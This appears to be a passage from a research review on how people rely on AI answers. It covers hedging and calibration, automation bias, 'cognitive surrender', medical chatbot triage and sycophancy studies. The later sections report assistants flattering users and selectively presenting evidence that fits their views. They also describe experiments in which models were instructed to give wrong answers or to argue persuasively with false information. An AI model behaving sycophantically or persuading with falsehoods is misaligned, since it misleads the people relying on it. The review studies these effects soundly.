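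How much people rely on an answer nevertheless varies widely with the phrase used. In an earlier experiment with trivia questions, *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) found that people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% when it began "I'm pretty sure it's", and 96% when it began "I am certain it's". All the rates are multiples of 4%, which suggests only about 25 judgements per phrase, so small differences between phrases mean little.

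The participants in that experiment had little information besides the phrase. A hedge probably has less effect in the middle of a long, detailed answer than next to a one-word reply. That would fit the weak response to hedges in the real conversations Biswas and Lin studied.

### What people think models know

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared a model's internal confidence with people's confidence in its answers. The study gave 301 people in the United States 40 questions each, along with a model's answer to each question and usually an explanation. Participants estimated the chance that each answer was right, without seeing the model's probabilities. Some saw multiple-choice exam questions answered by GPT-3.5 or Google's PaLM 2, and others saw trivia questions answered by a small version of GPT-4o.

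In the first experiment, 122 people read the models' default explanations. The table shows how well the models' probabilities and the people's estimates separated right answers from wrong ones.

| | AUC of the model's probabilities | Average AUC of people's estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o, trivia | 0.781 | 0.592 |

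The model's probabilities would favour a right answer over a wrong one about three times in four. People would do so only about six times in ten, which is not much better than guessing. Most of the information in the probabilities did not reach them. People who thought they knew a lot about a subject were not measurably better at judging the answers.

People's estimates were also worse calibrated than the models' probabilities, mainly because they were too high. UC Irvine (2025), announcing the study's publication in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, said it showed that people generally overestimate the accuracy of language models. The study is weak evidence for that general claim because the researchers chose questions to cover the whole range of model confidence, so the models were right on only 50% to 63% of them. A person with a realistic idea of how often these models were right in ordinary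 use might have overestimated their accuracy here. The choice of questions cannot as easily explain how poorly people told right answers from wrong ones, because the models' probabilities did much better on the same answers.

Steyvers and colleagues suggest that the explanations may have sounded so sure because training on human preferences favoured detailed, convincing answers, or because, once a model gives an answer, the most probable continuation is text that supports it. They did not test either idea.

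### Longer explanations and matched wording

In the second experiment, the researchers had the models write nine kinds of response for 179 new participants. Each response began with a statement that the model was not sure, somewhat sure or sure, regardless of its internal confidence, followed by a long explanation, a short one or none. The median length was 64 to 115 words for long explanations and 24 to 34 words for short ones, depending on the model.

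People's confidence followed the wording closely. It also rose with the length of the explanation, but the extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with only a statement of how sure the model was. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that people read the explanations superficially and took length as a sign of quality.

The researchers then examined what happens when the wording matches the model's internal confidence. They reanalysed the second experiment rather than showing matched explanations to a new group, and kept only the judgements in which the wording happened to fit, such as "I am not sure" on an answer the model had given a low probability. In this subset, people's estimates were better calibrated than with the default explanations and better separated right answers from wrong ones.

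This is good evidence that people can use such wording, but it comes from a simulation, and the participants saw phrases that were mostly unrelated to the model's confidence. People who spent weeks using an assistant whose wording matched its confidence might learn to rely on the phrases more, or might stop noticing them.

Participants also had to answer the multiple-choice questions themselves, and matched wording improved their estimates but did not make their answers more accurate. Knowing that the model's answer was doubtful didn't help people who didn't know a better one. Participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answer would have been right 39% of the time.

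### First-person hedges

In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) gave 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any source they liked. Three groups also saw answers taken from Microsoft's Copilot in 2023, four right and four wrong. One of these groups saw the answers without hedges. For the other two, half the answers began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") or impersonal ("There is uncertainty, but it seems..."). The researchers assigned the hedges at random, so they were unrelated to whether the answer was right.

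| | No hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the same answer as the AI | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Answered correctly | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| Confidence in the AI's answers (1–5) | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 | – |
| Willingness to use the AI (1–5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | – |

First-person hedges significantly reduced agreement with the AI and increased accuracy. Impersonal hedges had smaller, non-significant effects in the same directions. The two hedged groups did not differ significantly from each other on either measure, so these results don't show that only first-person hedges work. The groups did differ in willingness to use the system, which first-person hedges reduced, so a company might be reluctant to adopt them even though they seemed to help users most.

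The random hedges probably made people more accurate by leading them to look at other evidence. In the first-person group, people reported doing their own internet search for 34% of hedged answers, compared with 23% of unhedged ones. But accuracy in this group was almost the same on hedged answers (75.7%) as on unhedged ones (73.6%), so the hedges may have acted partly as a general warning that made people more careful with all of the system's answers.

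Such a warning was bound to look useful because half the answers were wrong. Even with the warning, people who had the AI were no more accurate than people without it, nearly all of whom searched the web themselves.

### Why a calibrated number may not improve decisions

An older experiment used a decision aid whose confidence scores were well calibrated. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) asked 72 people to predict from census data whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants made their own prediction, then chose between it and a model's. Some were also told how many times out of 10 the model was right on similar people.

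Participants who saw this message followed the model more when its confidence was above 80%, while the others followed it about equally often at every confidence level. The message therefore brought reliance closer to the model's reliability, but it had no significant effect on accuracy. The model was right on 75% of cases and people on 65%. People were less accurate than the model at every confidence level, and the cases that were hard for the model were also hard for them.

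On a yes-or-no question, a well-calibrated model is always at least 50% confident in its answer, because otherwise it would give the other one. A low score alone is therefore never a reason to choose the opposite answer. Suppose the model is 55% confident on each of 100 cases and gets 55 right. If people would get 65 of these right on their own, they gain 10 correct answers by using their own judgement whenever the score is 55%. If they would get only 52 right, they do better to accept the model's answer, as they would have without the score.

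People may also fail to act on a number that should change their decision. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants learned that an AI had been right about 76% of the time, but after seeing its answers they were right only 49.8% of the time. If the AI did about as well as its record, they could have been right much more often by accepting its answers.

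A confidence score is more useful when people can check answers. In the earlier example, a check took 4 minutes and fixed 80% of errors, and an uncorrected error lost the user 100 minutes, so checking saved time on average when the chance of error was above 5%. Suppose an assistant is 99% likely to be right on each of 80 answers and 80% likely on each of another 20. A user who knows only the average error rate, 4.8%, should check nothing, and will lose about 480 minutes to errors. A user who sees a calibrated score for each answer can check just the 20 doubtful ones. The checks take 80 minutes and the remaining errors take about 160, for a total of about 240 minutes, half the loss without scores.

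Whether people could check the model's answer may explain why the experiments disagree. Steyvers's and Zhang's participants could only accept the answer or rely on their own knowledge, and better information about confidence did not make them more accurate. Kim's participants could search the web, and those in the car experiment who saw doubtful figures in red could ask again. Accuracy improved in both experiments. The experiments differ in many other ways, so a proper test would give people the same calibrated scores with and without the chance to check.

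## How an available answer changes users' own certainty

People check an answer only if they think they need to, which depends partly on how much they believe they already know. Psychologists use the term *metacognition* for people's judgements about their own knowledge and thinking. One such judgement is whether they know enough to answer a question or should say "I don't know".

In a common account of how people decide whether to answer a question, they think of their best answer and give it if their confidence is above some threshold. The threshold should depend on the penalty for a mistake. If a right answer earns 10 cents, a wrong one loses 10 cents and "I don't know" earns nothing, answering pays on average when the answer is more than 50% likely to be right. If a wrong answer loses 30 cents, answering pays only above 75%. If there is no penalty, guessing can't lose them money, so people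 who abstain must have some other reason, such as honesty or lack of interest.

An AI's answer could make people abstain less by raising their confidence. Someone who is 30% sure of their own guess might be 75% sure of the AI's, which is reasonable if the AI is usually right. The AI's answer could also lower how confident people need to be before answering, so that they give answers they think are probably wrong, which is hard to defend when mistakes have serious consequences.

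### Search and the feeling of knowing

Researchers first studied this kind of effect with search engines. *Searching for Explanations* (Fisher, Goddu and Keil, 2015) reports nine experiments in which people who searched the internet for explanations came to overrate their own understanding, even of unrelated subjects. Looking up how a zip works teaches someone about zips, but gives them no reason to feel better informed about hurricanes.

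According to the paper's summary, quoted by the blog Information Literacy (2015), the effect remained when the researchers controlled for how long people spent on the task and what they read. Searchers may also have thought the question was about what they could explain with the internet's help, so the researchers asked people to predict how active their brains would be while they answered. Searchers predicted more activity.

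*Understanding why searching the internet inflates confidence in explanatory ability* (Eliseev and Marsh, 2023) replicated in four experiments the finding that people who search for explanations rate their ability to explain higher than people who read the same explanations without searching. *People mistake the internet's knowledge for their own* (Ward, 2021) found that people who used Google to answer general knowledge questions overestimated how much they would know without it. An overly optimistic prediction is stronger evidence of a mistake than a high self-rating, because a later test can prove the prediction wrong.

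One study found the opposite effect. About 100 people answered general knowledge questions, and half of the participants had internet access. According to Fortune (2015), those with access were about 5% more likely to say they didn't know. The University of Waterloo's *Access to the Internet makes us less willing to say we know* suggests that people may have wanted the chance to confirm an answer or satisfy their curiosity.

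The results may differ because participants judged their knowledge at different times. In the Waterloo study, they judged it before looking anything up, when it was easy to admit ignorance because they could search for the answer. Fisher's participants rated themselves after searching. With a chatbot or an AI summary, the answer is often on the screen before people have asked themselves whether they know it.

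### Wrong answers about films

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments, with 3,132 people, on how AI answers affect abstention. Everyone was asked the same six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline any of them. The researchers chose details that online text seldom mentions, so that their AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, would almost always get them wrong. They did not tell participants this.

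In the first experiment, participants with AI could send each question to the live model. They abstained on 6% of questions, compared with 36% for people without AI. The model failed to respond to about 10% of requests, so the researchers repeated the experiment with answers saved from the first. In the repeat, participants abstained on 3% of questions with AI and 44% without.

The other three experiments also used saved answers, and half the participants earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and got nothing for abstaining. They were told about the payments once at the start of the third experiment, and were reminded with every question in the last two. In the fifth, the AI's answer appeared automatically, as an AI summary does.

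| Experiment | Abstained, no AI | Abstained, with AI | Right, no AI | Right, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third, unpaid | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Third, paid | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Fourth, unpaid | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Fourth, paid | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Fifth (automatic advice), unpaid | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Fifth (automatic advice), paid | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

People with AI advice almost stopped answering "I don't know", whether or not they had asked for the advice. They also got fewer questions right in total, so the advice must have replaced some right answers they would have given on their own, as well as turning some "I don't know" answers into wrong ones.

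Unpaid participants with AI seem to have copied its answers almost every time. Two of the 18 saved answers (a green turtle and a white football shirt) match the researchers' own list of acceptable answers, although the researchers describe the saved answers as incorrect. Someone who copied every answer would therefore have scored up to 11%, about what the unpaid groups with AI scored.

In the third experiment, people also rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. Without payments, average confidence was 29.6 without AI and 75.9 with it. People without AI answered 28% of the questions correctly, which was close to their average confidence, but people with AI answered only 10% correctly.

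Payments made people with AI more careful. They asked for advice less often (4.9 times instead of 5.4 in the third experiment, and 4.5 instead of 5.3 in the fourth) and gave more right answers. In the fifth experiment they couldn't avoid seeing the advice, so they must have improved by rejecting more of it. The researchers had predicted that payments would raise abstention less when AI was available, but found no evidence of this. In the fourth experiment, payments raised abstention by 9 percentage points without AI and by 6 with it, a difference that was not significant.

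Even with the payments, people with AI were far too willing to answer. They lost between 36 and 39 cents on average over the six questions, when they could have lost nothing by abstaining every time. People without AI also answered more readily than the payments justified. Fewer than half of the answers they gave were right, so they lost between 3 and 7 cents.

Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that a fluent answer lowers the threshold at which people decide they know enough, but people with AI could also have kept the same threshold as everyone else and crossed it on most questions because they believed the AI. With payments, the best threshold was 50%, and people with AI reported an average confidence of 73.5. To show that the threshold had moved, the researchers would have to find that people with AI abstained less than people without it who were equally confident in a particular answer.

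The rise in confidence also differs from what Fisher and Ward found. Marcoccia's participants rated their confidence in an answer, which can reasonably go up when a trusted source supplies it, but they did not say whether they felt more knowledgeable themselves. The experiment therefore shows badly misplaced confidence in the AI's answers, but it does not show that people mistook the AI's supposed knowledge for their own.

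Newer models did much better on these questions. When the researchers put the questions to ChatGPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in July 2026, 13 of the 18 replies (72%) were right by the study's own list of acceptable answers. All three models failed on the question about which vehicle a character drives in an Italian comedy. If participants had copied these replies, their accuracy would have risen well above the roughly 27% that people achieved alone, and a confidence of 76 would have roughly matched it. Eighteen replies are too few for a precise estimate, but they show how much the size and direction of the effect on accuracy depend on the choice of model.

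### Hidden errors in a reasoning test

The film experiments had no condition in which the AI was usually right. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments that varied whether each AI answer was right or wrong. Including a small extra online sample, the experiments had 1,372 participants and 9,593 trials, where a trial is one person's attempt at one question.

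Participants answered seven questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which the obvious answer to each question is wrong. In the best-known question of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants with AI could consult a chatbot built on GPT-4o as much as they liked. It had hidden instructions to give either the right answer or the obvious wrong one, chosen at random for each question, with a short explanation.

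The first experiment had 359 participants. Those with the chatbot consulted it on a little over half the questions, and when they did, they followed right advice 92.7% of the time and wrong advice 79.8% of the time. The table shows how often people answered correctly in the first and third experiments. Its columns for right and wrong advice cover every question on which the chatbot was available, including those where the person did not consult it.

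| | No AI | Right advice available | Wrong advice available |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Third experiment, no payment or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third experiment, payment and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

In the first experiment, correct advice raised accuracy by 25 percentage points and wrong advice lowered it by 14 (the paper's abstract gives 15). Since about half the advice was wrong, people with the chatbot averaged about 51% accuracy, roughly 5 points better than people without it. If they behaved the same way at other error rates, the chatbot would raise average accuracy whenever it was right on more than about 36% of questions.

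The 79.8% also overstates how often the chatbot misled people, because its wrong answers were the ones that people tend to give anyway. Wrong advice reduced the number of correct answers by 14 per 100 questions, but people consulted the chatbot on only 53 of those questions. If the harm came only from those consultations, about 27% of them turned a right answer into a wrong one. People followed the wrong advice in about 80% of consultations, so in roughly two-thirds of the cases where they followed it, they would probably have been wrong without it.

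In the first experiment, participants' average confidence was 77% with the chatbot and 65% without it. This 12-point rise was more than twice the gain in accuracy, so the chatbot made participants more overconfident as well as slightly more accurate. Their confidence didn't fall measurably when they got more wrong advice.

In the second experiment, 228 of the 485 participants had 30 seconds per question and the rest had no time limit. Everyone also answered one question without the chatbot, which 46.9% of people without a time limit got right, compared with 32.6% of those with one. Time pressure did not make people consult the chatbot more often, and it had no measurable effect on how well they told right advice from wrong.

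In Shaw and Nave's analysis of all three of their experiments together, time pressure lowered accuracy by 13.5 points both without AI and with correct AI advice. People under time pressure scored higher with correct advice than with none, but the advice did not reduce the effect of time pressure. Shaw and Nave nevertheless conclude that accurate AI "buffered" that effect.

In the third experiment, with 450 people, one group earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned after every question whether they had been right. They rejected wrong advice 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% in the control group, and followed right advice slightly more often. They were therefore better at telling right advice from wrong, rather than just more suspicious of all advice. The same people got both the money and the feedback, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

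People who received payment and feedback still did worse when the advice was wrong, answering correctly 45.5% of the time, 19 points below their score on the question without AI. Overall, a chatbot that was wrong half the time did not improve their accuracy, which averaged 63% with it and 64% without. The control group averaged 50% with it and 42% without. Unreliable advice seems to have helped mainly the people who were making less effort, although the scores without AI come from only one question per person.

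### What "cognitive surrender" means

Shaw and Nave use the term *cognitive surrender* for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. The concept is part of their Tri-System Theory, which adds AI as "System 3" to fast intuition (System 1) and slow deliberation (System 2), the two systems many psychologists use to describe thinking. They contrast surrender with *cognitive offloading*, in which people delegate a limited task to a tool but stay in charge of the reasoning, as when they use GPS to navigate.

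The distinction between surrender and offloading concerns how people think, but Shaw and Nave inferred it from people's answers. In cases where people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they counted following the advice as surrender (73.2% of cases) and rejecting it and answering correctly as offloading (19.7%). In the rest, people rejected the advice but still answered incorrectly.

On this measure, someone who works through the chatbot's explanation and finds it convincing counts as having surrendered, just like someone who copies the answer without reading the explanation. Someone who ignores the chatbot and solves the problem alone counts as having offloaded, although they delegated nothing that contributed to their answer. The 73.2% is therefore a rate of following wrong advice, and some of the people who followed it may have thought hard about it.

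### Surrender or sensible deference?

Another possible explanation is that people were deferring to a source they had good reason to trust. Shaw and Nave concede that surrender is "not inherently irrational" and may even be the best policy when the AI is statistically better than the person. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that their design rules out sensible deference because the AI was almost always wrong. But participants didn't know that, and whether it was reasonable to trust the AI depends on what they could have known. Many had probably used assistants that answered most factual questions correctly.

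Sensible deference explains most of the results in both studies. It predicts that people will usually follow the advice and become more confident, and that accuracy will rise or fall with the quality of the advice. It also explains why people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers, although Shaw and Nave measured trust after the task. In their first experiment, people who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to follow wrong advice, which makes sense because people who can solve a problem themselves have less reason to defer.

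The effect of payments is harder to explain this way. Payments don't change how likely the AI is to be right, so someone who already believed it was the better source should have followed it just as often when paid. Yet Marcoccia's paid participants asked for less advice and overrode more of it, even without feedback. Some of them must have had doubts or knowledge that they hadn't bothered to use when nothing was at stake. Not using them could be a sensible way to save effort on a question that doesn't matter, but it shows that people weren't simply following their best estimate of who was right.

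Shaw and Nave reason that if people defer because they think the AI is accurate, seeing its errors should make them defer less. People who got payment and feedback rejected wrong advice twice as often, as expected if their deference was sensible, but they still followed it more than half the time. Shaw and Nave take this as a sign of surrender, though seven questions gave people little chance to learn how often the chatbot was wrong. People might learn more about this over many conversations, or less if nobody tells them when the chatbot is wrong.

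### Surrender or automation bias?

Shaw and Nave say that automation bias concerns specific errors of omission and commission, while surrender is a broader disposition to depend on AI. But researchers have long used "automation bias" for the tendency behind those errors as well, and adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny is very close to that tendency. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also applies the term "automation bias" to AI tools, and describes a preference for mental shortcuts as a strong predictor of it.

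The new results also resemble those from Skitka's flight simulator study, in which students often followed wrong instructions from the aid but did better overall with it than without it. Marcoccia and colleagues note that Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reduced such errors in 2000 by holding people accountable for accuracy, much as payments did in the new study.

In the studies by Marcoccia and by Shaw and Nave, people gave up right answers they could have reached themselves. Automation bias explains this more easily than sensible deference does, but neither study proves that it was bias. Rosbach and colleagues recorded their pathologists' own judgements before showing them the AI's, but the other two studies did not, so the lost answers show up only as a difference between groups. Some of those answers may have been lucky guesses, which it would have been reasonable to give up.

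Education provides the strongest case for a separate term. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) uses the distinction between surrender and offloading to explain why students retained less knowledge after using generative AI for mathematics, an effect that calculators and search engines had not had. A calculator does the arithmetic but leaves the student to decide what to calculate, while a chatbot can do both. Automation bias doesn't describe this difference well, because a student can lose practice by copying answers that are all correct. But a student who copies homework to finish sooner may not believe the answers or care whether they are right, so a loss of learning is weak evidence about how people form beliefs.

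Shaw and Nave's experiments did little to test their further claim of a "System 3". The experiments show that people's accuracy follows the AI's, which would also be expected if people treated AI as a trusted adviser. The paper is a preprint from January 2026, and criticism of it in academic journals is hard to find, but Sherman and Klein (2023) had already disputed the two-system approach it extends. They argue that the approach constrains models of thinking unnecessarily, and that researchers should test how far a process has the features of either system instead of assuming it.

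An experiment could tell these accounts apart by recording people's first answers and their confidence in them, then telling some people that the AI is right on 90% of such questions and others that it is right on 20%. If people were deferring sensibly, those told 20% would mostly keep their own answers. If they followed the advice anyway, that would be much better evidence of surrender or automation bias. The experiment should also show some people the same text as the work of a human expert. If they followed it just as readily, the explanation would have to be about advice in general, and would not need a third system of thought or a bias specific to machines.

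## How conversation shapes what users ask, believe and trust

In most experiments on AI answers, researchers wrote the questions, and often the answers too. People who use an assistant for their own purposes have to decide what to tell it, and what they leave out may matter more than how much they trust the reply. The assistant also adapts to what they write, unlike an engine warning, which is the same for every pilot. Over many conversations, people form an opinion of how good the assistant is, usually without finding out which of its answers were right.

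### Ten medical scenarios

Many people now describe their symptoms to a chatbot before they talk to a doctor. *CARE-Bench* (2026), which tests chatbots' medical advice, cites a poll by the health policy organisation KFF in which 32% of US adults had used a chatbot for health information in the past year. Of these users, 41% said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a health professional.

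In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested whether chatbots help people decide what level of care to seek. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about conditions ranging from a common cold to bleeding on the brain. They agreed on the right response to each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions each scenario could indicate. The researchers then asked 1,298 people in the UK to imagine having the symptoms, choose a level of care and name the conditions behind their choice.

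Three groups each used a chatbot built on one of three models: GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a website they trusted, usually the National Health Service's. Each group gave 600 responses. The researchers also gave the full scenarios and the same questions directly to the models.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
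|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentioned one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant named one in the final answer | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% |
| Model alone chose the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chose the right level of care | Under 44.2% | Under 44.2% | Under 44.2% |

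The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users. If a third of the chatbot users named one, about 47% of the control group would have. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing the level of care. About 43% of all responses on level of care were right, and people in every group tended to underestimate how urgent the case was.

### Where the diagnosis got lost

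When given the whole scenario, the chatbots named a relevant condition in about 95 of 100 cases, averaged over the three models. In conversation with participants, they mentioned one in about 69, and participants included one in fewer than 35 of their final answers. So the chatbots missed a relevant condition in about 26 more cases when talking with participants, and in at least another 34 they mentioned one but the participant's final answer left it out.

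Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations. In 16, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and in nine of those the user never added to it. Some users asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, and one held back details to test the chatbot. The models also made mistakes. One told a user to call part of a US phone number and, in the same conversation, the Australian emergency number.

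Small differences in wording may have mattered too. Newsmax's *Study* (2026), a Reuters story, describes two people given the same scenario, a potentially fatal type of bleeding on the brain. One wrote of the "worst headache ever", and the chatbot correctly sent them to hospital. The other wrote of a "terrible" headache, and the chatbot advised lying down in a dark room. Two conversations cannot show that the wording caused the difference, since a model can give different replies to identical messages. But a doctor would have asked how bad the headache was and how it started, instead of relying on the patient to choose a telling phrase.

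Participants often left the right condition out of their answers even when the chatbot had suggested it. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were on the doctors' lists. Participants named an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were on the lists, so they were hardly better than chance at picking the right suggestions.

Automation bias does not explain most of this failure. The researchers counted an answer as correct if any condition in it was on the doctors' list, and they did not penalize wrong ones. A participant with automation bias who copied down everything the chatbot suggested would have been right in about 69% of cases, twice as often as participants actually were. Telling these users to trust the chatbot less would not have helped them describe their symptoms, and might have led them to leave out more of its correct suggestions.

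Automation bias could still explain part of the gap between the chatbot users and the control group. Two-thirds of the chatbots' suggestions were wrong, and some users may have accepted a wrong one in place of a better idea of their own. The researchers didn't record what users thought before consulting a chatbot, so it's unknown how often this happened.

The usual tests of medical chatbots would not have revealed the problem. In some scenarios, the models answered more than 80% of related medical exam questions correctly, but fewer than 20% of the people using them succeeded. Bean and colleagues also had GPT-4o play the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than real people did, and they did well on different scenarios.

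### Would newer models do better?

The participants used the chatbots between August and October 2024, so the models are now very old. According to CNA's *Health advice from AI chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows*, OpenAI responded that its current models are significantly better at health questions than GPT-4o, the model in the study, which it has since withdrawn. But GPT-4o already named a relevant condition 95% of the time when it had the whole scenario. More medical knowledge could have added at most five points to that figure, while about 60 points were lost in the conversations with participants.

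A co-author of the study writes in Business Standard's *AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself* that studies of newer models advising patients on where to seek care suggest the same problems remain. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) similarly argues that most tests start with a well-described case, and so skip the stage at which a patient's vague or misleading account has to be turned into a usable description. Only a repeat of Bean's experiment with current models and human participants would show whether the gap has closed, and such a repeat is hard to find. Bean's team plans further studies in other countries and languages, and over time.

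Newer models could reduce the loss of information by asking better questions. In *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025), people asked about their own health, and some used an assistant designed to draw out missing details before giving a full answer. They rated it more helpful and relevant than an ordinary one, and in earlier interviews people had accepted waiting several turns for an answer. These ratings don't show that the advice was more accurate or that people acted on it. Better questions also wouldn't stop people from overlooking a correct suggestion once they have it.

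Users who know what to report seem to gain much more. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* describes a trial with 68 students, in which 77.5% of diagnoses were right with a language model and 32.4% without one. Medical students know which findings matter and can recognise a plausible diagnosis in a list, both of which Bean's participants found difficult.

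Some questions also need less description than others. Chatbots did as well as search at increasing political knowledge in a study by the UK AI Security Institute, *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025). Someone who wants to know a party's housing policy can name the party and the policy, but someone with a pain in the side may not know that a recent flight is relevant.

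Bean's participants were given written scenarios with invented symptoms, so real patients might behave differently. Patients have more reason to be careful, and they can answer questions about details the scenarios left out. But they may also be frightened or in pain, and they don't have a written list of their symptoms.

### Agreement and one-sided evidence

Users' messages often reveal what they hope to hear, and this also affects the reply. *Sycophancy* means telling users what they want to hear. Agreeing with someone who is right need not be sycophantic, so researchers usually compare assistants that differ in how readily they agree. For example, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) compares an assistant that supports the user's views with one that presents several perspectives without taking sides. Some of its studies also include an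 assistant that argues back.

A sycophantic assistant can mislead people without saying anything false. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) distinguishes sycophancy from hallucination because a sycophantic reply selects what fits the user's existing belief, whereas a hallucination introduces a falsehood. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a new job would suit them. There are five good reasons on each side, and each reason in favour doubles the odds while each reason against halves them. All ten reasons together leave the chance at 50%. If the assistant mentions only three reasons in favour and one against, and the user assumes there are no others, the user's estimate rises to 80%, or odds of 4 to 1.

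Checking each statement would not expose this problem, because every statement is true. The user would have to look for what the assistant left out.

*AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026) tries to separate the effect of one-sided information from the effect of flattery. The experiment was about ranked-choice voting, in which voters put the candidates in order of preference. The researchers randomly varied whether the AI gave information for or against the system, and whether its tone was neutral or highly sycophantic. The information strongly affected people's attitudes to ranked-choice voting. The sycophantic tone had a smaller but statistically significant effect of its own.

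This result suggests that people respond mainly to what an assistant tells them, and less to how pleasantly it does so. However, the researchers assigned the slant at random, regardless of the user's views, whereas a sycophantic assistant slants its information to match them. In ordinary use, part of the strong effect of one-sided information would therefore be an effect of sycophancy, so the result does not show that sycophancy matters little. The comparison also depends on how strongly the researchers varied slant and tone. Information wholly for or against a policy is about as biased as information can be, and it is hard to say what an equally extreme tone would be.

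People who already knew about ranked-choice voting were less swayed by both the information and the tone. People who believed less strongly that machines are objective were also less swayed, at least by the biased information. Surprisingly, so were people with more prior trust in AI. In Xu and colleagues' experiment on AI summaries, by contrast, people who trusted AI more were swayed more by summaries of benefits. The results may differ because "trust in AI" means different things in different questionnaires, or because some people trust AI after using it a lot and learning its faults.

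### Does sycophantic advice push people further?

If an assistant favours what users already think, people who start on opposite sides should move further apart. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) tested this in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* with 1,500 people and 30 kinds of decision, such as how to invest money, how much to give to a stranger and what a piece of evidence implies. Each person made ten decisions. They first indicated which way they were leaning. Then they had no chat, a chat with an ordinary AI model, or a chat with a version instructed to be more sycophantic, before making a final choice.

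The ordinary model was already sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument that supported the person's leaning than one that opposed it. Yet among people who talked to it, the choices of those who had leaned in opposite directions were 0.22 standard deviations closer together than among people who had no chat. Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers to predict the result, and 82% expected the opposite.

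The more sycophantic version was 59 points more likely to raise a supporting argument. With this version, people's choices did not move as close together, but they were not measurably further apart than without a chat. Sycophancy had an effect, but the information in the replies outweighed it. Even a reply that mostly supports someone's view may include a fact or an objection they hadn't considered.

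When people's choices become more alike, that doesn't necessarily mean they are better, because people would also converge if they all deferred to the same assistant, whether it was right or wrong. In this experiment the advice did help on tasks that had a right answer, raising accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations. People's confidence rose about as much on those tasks as on tasks that depended on their own preferences, where no test could show whether the extra confidence was justified.

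Most participants had probably never thought about these tasks and had little reason to defend their first leaning. Political opinions may work differently. PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* reports experiments in which sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while disagreeable ones had the opposite effect. Conlon and Schwardmann point out that standard models had no effect in the same research, so these results show what effects a company could produce if it tried. They also sent the opening messages from their own experiment to 54 other models, which were on average about as sycophantic as the ordinary model in that experiment, with no clear rise over time.

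Participants in the experiments PsyPost describes tended to see sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and disagreeable ones as highly biased. This is a problem for user calibration, because someone who thinks they are right will take agreement as a sign of good judgement. It may also help explain why people agreed with wrong answers more often when Yazan's chatbot was warm.

### Five conversations with an adviser

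*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on whether people learn how far to trust an assistant by using it repeatedly. Participants answered 30 two-option questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic. For example, they had to say when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day reaches half its day-10 size (day 9, not day 5). They rated their confidence in each answer, then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered those five again.

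The researchers told the model acting as adviser which answer to argue for, instructed it to be as persuasive as possible and allowed it to use false information. On the first four questions, a "helpful" adviser always argued for the right answer and an "unhelpful" adviser for the wrong one. Each agreed with the participant's own answer on two of these questions and disagreed on the other two. On the fifth question, the adviser always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers measured how often participants switched to its answer.

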